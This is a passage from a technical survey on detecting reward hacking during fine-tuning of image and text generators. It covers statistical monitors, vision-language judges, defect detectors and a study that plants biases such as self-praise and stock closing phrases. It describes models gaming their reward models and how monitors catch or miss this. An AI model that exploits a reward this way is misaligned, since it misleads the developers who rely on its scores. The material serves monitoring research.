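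m(d + 1, n) = m(d, 1)/1 + m(d, 2)/2 + … + m(d, n)/n

For 50 images, this gives 4.5 undominated images with two reward models and 19 with four. A new base image would be undominated by those 50 about 9% of the time with two reward models and 38% of the time with four, so an alarm that went off for every undominated new image would be useless with four.

Ilienko and Jin (2026) show in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, as the number of points n grows, almost none of them dominates any other once the number of independent scores passes about 2.9 × log n. For 50 images, that is about 11 reward models. Scores from real reward models are partly correlated, so their frontiers are smaller than they would be with independent scores. Even so, it's safer to test each reward model against its own bound and to use the frontier only for pairs.

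### How often an unchanged generator beats the bound

If training has changed nothing, a new image is another draw from the base model. It is then as likely as each of the 50 stored images to have the highest score, so it exceeds the bound with probability 1/51, or about 2%. This holds for any reward model and any prompt, as long as the images are independent draws and ties are negligible.

A check usually generates several new images. With M base images and n new ones, at least k of the new ones beat the bound exactly when the top k places in the combined ranking all go to new images. There are C(M + n, k) equally likely ways to fill those places, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In C(n, k) of them, every place goes to a new image. So

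P(at least k new images beat the bound) = C(n, k) / C(M + n, k)

For M = 50 and n = 20, the probabilities are as follows.

| New images above the bound | Probability if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 28.6% |
| At least 2 | 7.9% |
| At least 3 | 2.1% |
| At least 4 | 0.53% |
| At least 5 | 0.13% |
| At least 6 | 0.03% |

So one image above the bound means very little, but three out of 20 is fairly unusual. Statisticians call this an exceedance test. Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, traces it to Gumbel and von Schelling (1950) and gives the exact distribution behind the formula.

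All 20 images face the same bound, so if the 50 base images happen to score poorly, the bound is too low for all 20 at once. Treating the images as independent tests, each with a 1/51 chance of a false alarm, would put the probability of three or more false alarms at 0.7%, a third of the correct value.

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the tests share a reference set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can rise to 20.5% in large samples with three new observations for every reference observation.

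The same problem persists across checks because the monitor reuses the same base images. The 2% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible base samples. Each stored sample has its own fixed rate, and Bates and colleagues give the distribution of these rates. With 50 base images, there is a 7.7% chance that more than 5% of new base images would score above the stored bound. Among 50 probe prompts, about four would have a bound that low and would keep producing false alarms. When a prompt raises an alarm, developers should therefore draw new images from both models and repeat the test.

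A bound can also be too high if one base image happened to get an extreme score. The remedy is to count new images that score above, say, the third-highest base score instead of the highest. At least five of 20 new images would score above the third-highest by chance 1.8% of the time, so requiring five is about as strict as requiring three above the maximum.

Stoimenova and Balakrishnan (2016), in *Sidák-type tests for the two-sample problem based on precedence and exceedance statistics*, tested this idea with a related statistic that adds up counts from both ends of the ranking. With 20 observations per sample and one particular size of difference, the version based on the most extreme values detected the difference 79% of the time, while the version that started from the third value at each end detected it 84% of the time. With ten observations per sample, however, the version that started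 from the third value did slightly worse.

### Good images beat the bound too

A generator that has truly improved can also exceed the bound. Images from a model trained with PG-OT, the method Ba and colleagues propose, beat the base model's on HP 85% of the time, and annotators usually preferred them. The exceedance test would probably have raised alarms on HP throughout that training run, even though it went well.

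An alarm therefore shows only that the training reward has risen by more than chance would explain. The next step is to check a held-out reward on the same prompt, preferably one meant to measure the same quality, and to look at the images if the held-out reward has fallen. Even if both have risen, it is worth looking at a few of the images.

### Joint domination and joint collapse

Ba and colleagues propose two statistics that combine several reward models and all prompts. Each compares an image from the fine-tuned generator with a base image for the same prompt.

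- The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of pairs in which the new image dominates the base image.
- The joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share of pairs in which the base image dominates the new one.

The paper describes collapse as a fall in score on every reward model, but its formula uses dominance, which allows ties. Under the formula, an image has collapsed if its score falls on one reward model and stays the same on the other three. This hardly matters when scores have many decimals, because ties are rare. It would matter for a reward model that often gives two images the same score, so a monitor should require the score to fall on every reward model.

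The table gives the main results on PartiPrompts, a standard set of prompts. Each of the first four numeric columns shows how often the fine-tuned generator's image scored higher than the base model's on one reward model. JDR₂ uses only the ICT and HP reward models, and the other two rates use all four.

| Trained on | HPS | HP | CLIP | ICT | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
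| ICT | 48.71% | 36.83% | 47.06% | 56.99% | 20.59% | 7.66% | 10.17% |
| HP | 57.29% | 90.26% | 44.30% | 52.45% | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| CLIP | 46.81% | 47.06% | 52.63% | 48.96% | 23.77% | 8.09% | 9.07% |
| HPS | 88.30% | 41.67% | 37.07% | 50.12% | 20.77% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| All four, equal weights | 82.97% | 52.08% | 47.43% | 51.10% | 26.59% | 12.68% | 3.19% |
| PG-OT | 61.70% | 85.23% | 43.63% | 56.43% | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

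One of these figures is inconsistent with the others. The generator trained on HP won on ICT in 52.45% of pairs and on HP in 90.26%, so at least 52.45 + 90.26 − 100 = 42.7% of its images must have won on both, but the table gives 36.15%. Ties could explain the gap only if they affected more than 6% of the images and Ba and colleagues counted them as wins in the single rates but not in the joint one. They measure their method's 11-point gain in JDR₂ against the 36.15%. If the correct value is at least 42.7%, the gain is at most 5.3 points.

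For the other rows, JDR₂ is close to the product of the two separate win rates. For PG-OT, the product is 56.43% × 85.23% = 48.1%, and the reported JDR₂ is 47.98%. So on these two reward models, the joint rate adds almost no information beyond the separate rates.

The improvement in JCR₄ is also very small. The best competing generator, trained on ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS in the ratio 2:3:2:3, had a rate of 2.57%, compared with 2.39% for PG-OT. PartiPrompts has about 1,600 prompts, so with one image per prompt, the difference is about three images.

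### What the joint rates would be without any training

A JDR₄ of 8% looks like a failure, since it means that only one image in twelve improved on every reward model. But it needs comparing with what happens when nothing changes. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the base image, it has a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one reward model. With independent reward models, both joint rates are then

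- 0.5² = 25% for two reward models
- 0.5⁴ = 6.25% for four

The joint rates are higher if the reward models partly agree. For example, if the score differences follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, both rates are 33% for two reward models and 20% for four. A JDR₄ of 17.10% could therefore be a large improvement or no improvement, depending on how strongly the scores correlate.

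ICT and HP are nearly independent, which suggests that the right baseline for Ba and colleagues' results is much closer to 6.25% than to 20%. If so, PG-OT did improve on the base model, and the generators trained on ICT, CLIP or HPS alone barely differed from it on this measure. But Ba and colleagues don't report the rates for the base model against itself, and the base model's row in one of their tables is blank.

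Developers can measure this zero point by pairing two base images generated from the same prompt. The two images need different seeds, since the same seed would produce the same image twice. The comparison with the fine-tuned generator should also use different seeds, so that both rates contain the same amount of random variation.

### Why the collapse rate misses ordinary hacking

Reward hacking raises the training reward. The joint collapse rate counts an image only if every score falls, so it misses successfully hacked images if the training reward is one of the scores.

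The generator trained on HPS shows how large this effect is. Its JCR₄ was only 3.06%, the lowest of the four generators trained on a single reward. But 88.30% of its images scored higher on HPS than the base model's, so they could not count toward JCR₄ regardless of how they looked. JCR₄ could not have exceeded 11.7% even if all the other images had scored lower than the base model's on every measure.

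The same ceiling was 9.7% for the generator trained on HP, 43.0% for ICT and 47.4% for CLIP. The two generators with high ceilings are also the two with high collapse rates. Much of the ranking therefore reflects how far each run raised its own training reward, so the ranking is weak evidence of which reward model did the most damage.

A collapse rate on held-out rewards doesn't have this problem. Ba and colleagues don't report one, but the separate win rates allow an estimate. For the generator trained on HPS, the other three reward models are held out. If wins on them were independent, the share of images that fell on all three would be

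0.4988 × 0.5833 × 0.6293 = 18.3%

The share that rose on all three would be 7.7%, below the zero point of 12.5% for three independent reward models. So the generator that looks safest by JCR₄ looks worse than the base model on both counts once HPS is left out.

Their average scores also include three reward models that they used in none of the training runs.

| Generator | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward |
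|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.277 | 22.744 | 1.150 |
| Trained on HPS | 6.344 | 22.690 | 1.179 |
| Trained on HP | 6.288 | 22.769 | 1.169 |
| Trained on all four, equal weights | 6.284 | 22.690 | 1.146 |
| PG-OT | 6.359 | 22.816 | 1.181 |

PG-OT and the generator trained on HP improved on all three reward models. The generator trained on HPS lost a little on PickScore, and the one trained on equal weights lost a little on PickScore and ImageReward. These changes are tiny, and without the spread of the scores it's impossible to tell whether they are due to chance. Joint rates on these three models would have been a fairer test than JCR₄.

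The human evaluation is another reason to doubt JCR₄, because a generator with fewer collapsed images seems to have done worse with people. Annotators compared PG-OT's images with those of each competing generator. The 2:3:2:3 generator had the lowest collapse rate of these competitors, but annotators preferred PG-OT's images to its images 79.6% of the time, more often than they preferred them to the base model's. The generator trained with a squared loss had a much higher collapse rate of 6.68%, but annotators preferred PG-OT's images to its images only 68.8% of the time. The percentages are consistent with as few as 93 comparisons per generator, so each could have a standard error of four or five points.

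The domination rate may be more useful during training. Ba and colleagues plotted JDR₄ over time and report that it fell rapidly in the runs with a single reward. They don't compare when it fell with when human experts saw hacking begin, so the plots don't show whether it would have given an early warning.

These are reasons to compute both rates only on held-out rewards. Reporting them for each type of prompt also helps, because a single rate for the whole set can hide damage to a few prompts, just as an average can.

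### Testing many prompts at once

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate works well for one prompt. With 50 prompts and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Even the stricter rule, which requires three images above the bound, gives at least one false alarm in 65% of checks, so developers would soon start ignoring the alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual remedy. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. For m prompts and a limit of α, it works like this:

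1. Calculate a p-value for each prompt, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no higher than α × k/m.
4. Raise an alarm for the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

With 50 prompts and α = 5%, the limit is 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the next and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. A prompt needs a very small p-value to raise an alarm if it is the only one that has gone wrong, but the limits are easier to meet when many have. When nothing has changed, the procedure raises any alarm in at most 5% of checks.

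This guarantee needs either independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Each prompt has its own base images and new images, so the tests for different prompts are independent when the generator is unchanged. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure also works when many new observations share one reference sample, although only on average over reference samples. Neither result covers reward models whose scores move in opposite directions on the same images, so it's simpler to apply the procedure to the training reward and use the held-out rewards only on the prompts it flags.

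The number of images limits what the procedure can find. With one new image per prompt, the p-value is

(1 + number of base images that score at least as high) / 51

The p-value cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02, so the procedure would raise no alarm unless at least 20 of the 50 prompts had a new image above the bound. With 20 new images per prompt, a prompt with six images above the bound has a p-value of 0.0003, which is low enough to raise an alarm on its own.

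A permutation test can give a p-value for a statistic that has no p-value formula, such as the change in the average score. The test pools the base and new scores for a prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test on text generators, followed by Benjamini-Hochberg, to decide which features of a reward are unusually active in hacked answers. Its formula can return a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any limit, if none of about 1,000 random samples matches the real result. Adding one to both the number of matches and the number of samples, as in the formula above, avoids this.

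Repeated checks create the same problem over time. If eight independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned checks keeps the chance of any false alarm during the run at 5% or less, but makes each check less sensitive.

These corrections only limit alarms caused by chance, and after a few hundred training steps most differences from the base model will be real.

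### A complete check

Suppose developers are training an image generator on HPS and have reached step 200. They have 50 probe prompts with 50 base images each, and they use ImageReward and VQAScore as held-out rewards. They generate 20 new images per prompt and count how many score above the HPS bound. These results are invented.

| New images above the bound | Number of prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
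| 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0053 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.000003 |

Nine prompts have a p-value below 5%, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps six of them. The sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0053, just under its limit of 0.006, while the next three are all 0.021, above their limits of 0.007 to 0.009. The fifth-smallest is also 0.0053, which is above its limit of 0.005, but the procedure keeps that prompt because the sixth passes. If the developers had divided the 5% among eight planned checks, only the top three prompts would have remained.

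The developers then draw 50 new base images and 20 new images from the current generator for each of the six prompts, and repeat the test. For each prompt, they also calculate how far the average held-out scores have moved, in units of the base model's standard deviation. The standard error of each change is about √(1/50 + 1/20) = 0.26.

| Prompt | Above the bound, first test | Above the bound, repeat | Change in ImageReward | Change in VQAScore |
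|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of a fisherman | 9 | 8 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Neon street at night | 6 | 5 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Bowl of fruit | 6 | 6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Fox in the snow | 5 | 4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Three cups on a shelf | 4 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Harbour in watercolour | 4 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The harbour was probably a false alarm, since one image above the bound happens by chance 29% of the time. The fisherman and the neon street are the most suspicious because HPS and ImageReward both predict human preference, yet one has risen past its bound while the other has fallen by more than three standard errors. For the cups, only the text-match score has fallen, so the generator may be drawing more attractive cups but the wrong number of them.

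A joint collapse rate over all 50 prompts would have shown very little. If the other 44 prompts behave like the base model and the two held-out rewards are independent, about 26% of pairs fall on both rewards, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The developers should compare the images of the fisherman, the street and the cups with base images for the same prompts. They should also check a few images of the fruit and the fox, even though ImageReward rose for both, because it also rose in the earlier experiment in which training on HPS left the images over-saturated.

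## Inspecting images with a vision-language judge

Scores can flag the images of the fisherman, the neon street and the three cups, but they don't show what is wrong with them. A viewer may notice at once that the fisherman has six fingers, even if no reward model lowers its score for that. Inspection can also suggest a cause, because generators tend to collapse in recognisable ways depending on the reward model used to train them. Vertical stripes, for example, would suggest HPS.

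People can't look at every image from every check, so several groups have used vision-language models to inspect them. The groups differ mainly in what they show the model and what they ask it.

### An agent that can remove a reward

Ba and colleagues built an agent whose answers change the training run. They argue that a run is hard to rescue once the damage is severe, so the agent has to catch damage while it is slight. Its reference library, built before training, contains the mildly damaged images that the collapse signatures are based on.

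Every 100 training steps, the agent (GPT-4o in the main run) receives:

- an image from the base model, for reference
- a strip of four damaged images, one for each reward model
- the written description of each reward model's typical damage
- the step number, the rewards in use, the rewards already removed and the current training mode

If the agent then finds even slight damage, it is instructed to name the reward model causing the most obvious damage, and the program removes that reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. If the agent finds none, training continues, either in the same mode or in a new one.

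In offline mode, the training targets are the best combinations of scores among the base model's 50 images for each prompt. In online mode, they are the best combinations among the generator's current images, so the targets rise as the generator improves. Rising targets are riskier if a reward model is unreliable, so Ba and colleagues start offline.

The published description leaves out details needed to copy the agent. The instructions mention only the base image and the strip of damaged images, yet the sample answer refers to "the current image". Ba and colleagues don't say how many current images the agent inspects at each check, or for which prompts. The instructions also list the four reward models as the only possible causes of damage. If too high a learning rate had damaged the images, the agent would probably have attributed the damage to one of the rewards.

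### What happened in the full run

The run started in offline mode with all four rewards.

| Step | What the agent found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Over-saturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes | HPS removed, back to step 100 |
| 300, 400 and 500 | No damage | Training continued on CLIP, ICT and HP |
| 600 | Pixelated texture and lost detail | CLIP removed, back to step 500 |
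| 800 | No damage, and little further change in the images | Online training began on ICT and HP |

The two rollbacks discarded 200 steps, or about 20 minutes of training. They didn't undo all the effects of the removed rewards, because the checkpoint from step 500 had already been trained on CLIP for hundreds of steps.

Ba and colleagues call both of the removed rewards weak, but this gives little support to their view that weak rewards are easier to hack. Their written algorithm allows only weak rewards to be removed, and it switches to online mode only once all the remaining rewards are strong. The run could hardly have ended any other way, unless the agent had found no damage at all.

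An ablation gives some evidence that the agent helps. With offline training alone, 7.35% of images scored higher than the base model's on all four rewards and 7.23% scored lower on all four. With the agent added, those figures were 14.89% and 4.29%. The ablation doesn't include a run trained offline on ICT and HP from the start, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from noticing the damage at the right time or just from dropping two poor rewards.

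### Agreement with experts

Ba and colleagues compared three vision-language models with human experts on 200 samples. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 90.5% of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on 87.5% and GLM-4.5V on 84.0%. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen could be due to chance. This matters because Qwen's weights are public, so developers can keep the same version for a whole run, whereas a company that hosts a model may update it halfway through.

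Each GPT-4o check costs $0.015 and takes about 12 seconds, which adds about 2% to the time for 100 training steps. Ba and colleagues put the agent's share of the total training cost at 0.4%. Their timings imply a run of roughly 9,700 steps, with 97 checks costing about $1.50 in total. If that's right, the log covers less than a tenth of the run, and Ba and colleagues don't report what the later checks found.

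The accuracy figures don't show whether GPT-4o's 19 disagreements with the experts were false alarms, missed damage or a mixture. If half of the samples were hacked and all 19 errors were misses, GPT-4o missed 19% of the hacked images. If 180 of the samples were hacked, a program that always answered "hacked" would have scored 90%. A given accuracy is also much less useful when hacking is rare. The agent needs to recognise the damage and name the right reward model, but it is unclear whether agreement with the experts covers both or only the first.

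Another limit is that building the library of damaged images requires someone to have already seen the damage each reward model causes on a similar generator. Ba and colleagues present this as a small requirement because the work grows in proportion to the number of rewards. Four rewards need four sets of examples, whereas tuning their weights by trying five values for each would mean testing 625 combinations. However, two rewards might together cause damage that neither causes alone.

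They didn't test the agent on a reward model missing from the library. This would be easy with their existing images. They could delete the examples and description for HP, show the agent images damaged by HP, and count how often it still reports damage.

### A score for visible artifacts

Hong and colleagues' detector, ArtifactReward, doesn't need a separate library for each reward. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open vision-language model, with one yes-or-no question about a single image and turns the answer into a score. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"

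The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the image scores 0.25. This score keeps more information than a yes-or-no answer, because an image that narrowly passes scores lower than one that passes by a wide margin.

Hong and colleagues then improved the question without changing the judge's weights. In each round, a program tries several wordings of the question on images that people have labelled as clean or flawed, and collects the mistakes. A language model reviews some of the mistakes, criticises the wording and rewrites it. The program keeps the wordings that lead the judge to assign the highest probabilities to the right answers, and starts the next round from them.

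One resulting question tells the model to focus on irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The exception for style makes sense because a user may have asked for a melting clock, but it could also cause the model to miss some reward hacking. The question doesn't mention colour, so the model might treat HPS's over-saturation as a style.

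ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, tied in 2 and gave the wrong order in 39. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models. For the handbag and toaster, where HPS scored the flawed image higher, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.788 and the flawed one 0.438.

The 80% figure may be too high, because Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled samples to optimise the question and don't say whether these were separate from the 202 test pairs. The test also only measures which of two images scores higher, so it doesn't establish a score below which a single image should count as damaged.

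They also added ArtifactReward to the training reward. The table gives realism scores on the WISE benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro | With ArtifactReward added | 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro | With ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
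| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

For the larger generator trained on HPS, adding ArtifactReward raised realism from below the base model's level to well above it. It also brought the total WISE score to 0.488, above the base model's. The aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. They didn't have people rate the images.

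ArtifactReward scores every image, so developers can use it as a held-out reward in the per-prompt monitor. In the runs that didn't train on it, its score never rose meaningfully, even while the training rewards did. Developers who add it to the training reward lose this check, because the generator can then learn to exploit its mistakes too.

### Drift that one image can't show

A photorealistic picture of a girl in a forest is fine unless the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Even then, a judge may struggle to decide from that picture alone how much realism is too much. Comparing it with the base model's image for the same prompt makes the change from fine-tuning easier to see.

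In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of detector around this difference. They fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined a preference model with checklists of what each prompt requires and rules out. They then examined 205 failures from their best checkpoint and found two recurring problems.

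One was garbled text, such as the meaningless strings of letters the generator put on a napkin when the prompt called for no writing. The detector for this checks whether a single image is free of garbled, misspelled or needlessly repeated text.

The other was a drift towards photographs. When a prompt asked for the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model drew an illustration, but the fine-tuned generator made something close to a photograph. The detector for this drift shows the judge an image from each model and asks which is more photorealistic, allowing "same" as an answer. It asks twice, swapping the order of the images, because vision-language models can favour an image for its position. It runs only on prompts that ask for a non-photographic style.

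Both detectors use the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge. During training, if a detector finds a problem in an image whose preference score is above average, the program cuts that score to the average, so a normalised score of +1.5 becomes 0. A below-average score, such as −0.7, stays the same. An image that passes gets no bonus.

Ban and colleagues tested this design with two preference models: PickScore and one they trained on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. The table shows how often another vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the fine-tuned generator's image to the base model's.

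| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Veto on relevant prompts | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Veto on all prompts | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Bonus for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% |

Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors' checks worked much worse than the veto, probably because it made the detectors a target of optimization. Applying the vetoes to every prompt also hurt results with the Arena model but made no difference with PickScore.

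Adding the detectors didn't improve the overall win rate in the first two rows, and the small drops are within the margin of error. However, better text accounted for 9% of the generator's wins with the detectors and 3% without them. Averaging the weights of the two generators gave the highest win rates, 66.0% with the Arena model and 62.6% with PickScore. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single run.

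Ban and colleagues don't report how often the detectors were right. An ablation can't show this, because a veto may help training despite many errors, or fail to help even when it is accurate.

Auditing the images that lose to the base model's in comparisons is still useful for monitoring because it can find problems that nobody predicted, though only after they have appeared. Ba and colleagues, by contrast, needed examples of damage from each reward model before their run began.

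The direction of drift also varies. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the related generator FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward, and its images moved towards illustration and anime. A model built to spot fake photographs gave the images an average probability of being real of 0.211 before training and 0.149 after. A detector that looked only for excessive realism would have missed this shift, so it's better to count the judge's answers in both directions.

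### Locating each defect

Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to list every defect in an image, which gives people more to check than the single answer "damaged". For each defect, the model draws a box and gives the type, a short description and an importance score from 1 to 100. The type is "artifact" for visual flaws, such as fused fingers, and "misalignment" for conflicts with the prompt, such as three cats instead of two.

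Zhang and colleagues call the method Structured Defect Grounding (SDG). For training and testing, 112 annotators marked defects in 30,096 images from four recent generators. Gemini 3 Pro then expanded their descriptions and added the importance scores. The detector is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate the annotations, then used GRPO to reward better boxes, descriptions and importance scores.

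The table shows the results for artifacts on 1,151 test images. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The human row comes from 16 people who annotated the test images again.

| Detector | F1 for whether an image has an artifact | Artifact-free images wrongly flagged | F1 for the boxes |
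|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.736 | 88.2% | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.733 | 92.4% | 0.200 |
| SDG, before GRPO | 0.776 | 30.3% | 0.255 |
| SDG, after GRPO | 0.772 | 44.0% | 0.263 |
| Human annotators | 0.792 | 22.6% | 0.278 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro have decent scores in the first column, but they reported artifacts in about nine out of ten images that had none. About 59% of the images in the collection contain an artifact. If the test images have the same mix, a program that flagged every image would get an F1 of 0.739, slightly higher than either model's. Neither model was trained for this task, and instructions that ask for a list of defects may encourage a model to report some. GPT-4o did not necessarily do as badly for Ba and colleagues, whose agent had reference images and a different question, but these results are a good reason to ask for their false-alarm rate.

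SDG did much better. GRPO improved its boxes but also caused more false alarms, so the version from before GRPO may be the better monitor. Both versions had an advantage because they learned from the same group of annotators whose labels defined the right answers.

Human annotators often disagreed about where the defects were, and their box score was only 0.278. A variant of Zhang and colleagues' detector that skipped the written reasoning reached 0.288, so the human score isn't the upper limit they take it to be. Annotators agreed more about misalignments, where their box score was 0.409, compared with 0.387 for SDG after GRPO and 0.307 for Gemini 3 Pro.

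On images from another dataset, RichHF-18K, SDG found 69.8% of the images with artifacts and only half of those with misalignments. So it can miss many flawed images when they differ from its training data. Images from a hacked generator may differ even more, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether SDG can detect the start of hacking. SDG's instructions list distorted anatomy, warped geometry, garbled text and inconsistent lighting among the artifacts, but not over-saturated colour.

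Only about a quarter of the images in their collection had no defect of either kind, so a defect in a fine-tuned generator's image is weak evidence of reward hacking. Developers should compare the number and importance of its defects with those in base images for the same prompt. The boxes also show a human reviewer where to look, such as at the fisherman's hands if they have twice as many artifacts as in the base image.

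### A protocol for comparing images

No group has tested all of these ideas together, but they combine into a fairly simple procedure. For each prompt that the scores have flagged:

1. Pair 20 images from the current generator with 20 from the base model. Use the same prompt and sampling settings.
2. Make another 20 pairs that contain only base images, with one image in each pair labelled as "new" at random. These are controls.
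3. Mix all the pairs together and randomise the order of the two images. Show each pair to the judge again in the opposite order, and treat it as undecided if the verdict changes.
4. Ask which image has more visible damage or fits the requested style less well. Allow "same" as an answer.
5. Only then ask what the damage looks like and whether it matches a known collapse signature. Allow "none of these".
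6. Have people judge a sample of the pairs without seeing the model's verdicts.

The judge shouldn't be told which image is new or which rewards are in use. The agent's instructions listed the rewards and described their damage before the decision. That order could lead a model to report damage only because it had just read about it.

Suppose the judge finds more damage in the new image in 14 of the 20 fisherman pairs and in the base image in 2, with 4 undecided. If training had changed nothing, the judge would be equally likely to pick either image as more damaged, and the chance of it picking the new image in at least 14 of the 16 decided pairs would be about 0.2%. In the control pairs, where both images come from the base model, suppose it picks the "new" image 5 times and the other image 4 times, with 11 undecided. The judge then finds some differences in damage between ordinary base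 images but doesn't favour either side.

The judge should be asked a different question about the three cups. The number of cups is visible in a single image, so the judge should check each image separately, and the developers should compare the share of correct counts with the base model's. If the base model draws three cups in 12 of 20 images and the current generator does so in 4, training has probably made counting worse. If both do so in only 4, the problem existed before training.

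The human sample should include pairs in which the judge found no extra damage, because reviewing only the pairs it flagged can't reveal what it missed. People should also look at every "none of these" answer, since new kinds of damage are most likely to appear there. Once they confirm a new kind, they can add examples to the library for later checks.

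## Finding reward hacking in text, response by response

A text generator can exploit its reward with a sentence that looks harmless on its own, whereas over-saturated colours are visible in a single picture. One answer that ends "feel free to ask if you have more questions" is just polite, but if the share of answers ending that way rises from 2% to 80% during training, the reward model probably overrates the phrase. Most methods for finding reward hacking in text therefore compare a response with other responses. Some need only the saved logs, while others need access to the internals of the reward model or the generator.

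### Planting a bias so that the onset is known

Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when an ordinary run began to go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the fault themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, one language model grades each response against a rubric, and a second checks it for a planted feature:

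training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature, 0 if not)

They used four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one feature per run. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs, all except the closing phrase on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

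Wang and colleagues date the onset by finding the first step that meets two conditions. First, the average gap between the training reward and the clean score must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means that 16%, 20% or 24% of responses earn the 0.5 bonus. Second, the feature must appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a training reward of 0.99 or more. They date the onset with each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, take the most common date as the official onset, and use the earliest and latest dates as a range.

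Neither condition depends on whether the clean score has stopped rising. The onset therefore marks when a shortcut spreads, which may be before or after quality starts to fall. The second condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because a response with a clean score of 0.5 gets into the top group only if it receives the bonus.

Five of the researchers rated 120 responses from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. For 71% of the responses, all five agreed on whether the shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. People can therefore recognise these shortcuts consistently, but the ratings don't show that they would have agreed on the step at which a shortcut began.

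Hacking lowered benchmark scores, but not always enough to cancel the benefits of training. On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8 and a generator trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The generator that learned the closing phrase scored 43.2 and the one that learned the favoured words scored 44.4, both slightly above the base model. The one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three hacked generators from the VerInstruct runs scored below their base model.

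### How soon a shortcut appears and how fast it spreads

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, which is how early in training the generator starts to exploit it, from its exploitability, which is how quickly the shortcut spreads after that.

They relate discoverability to how often the feature accompanies good work in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The measure is the odds ratio:

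odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful responses) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful responses)

A response is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. If 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range |
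|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
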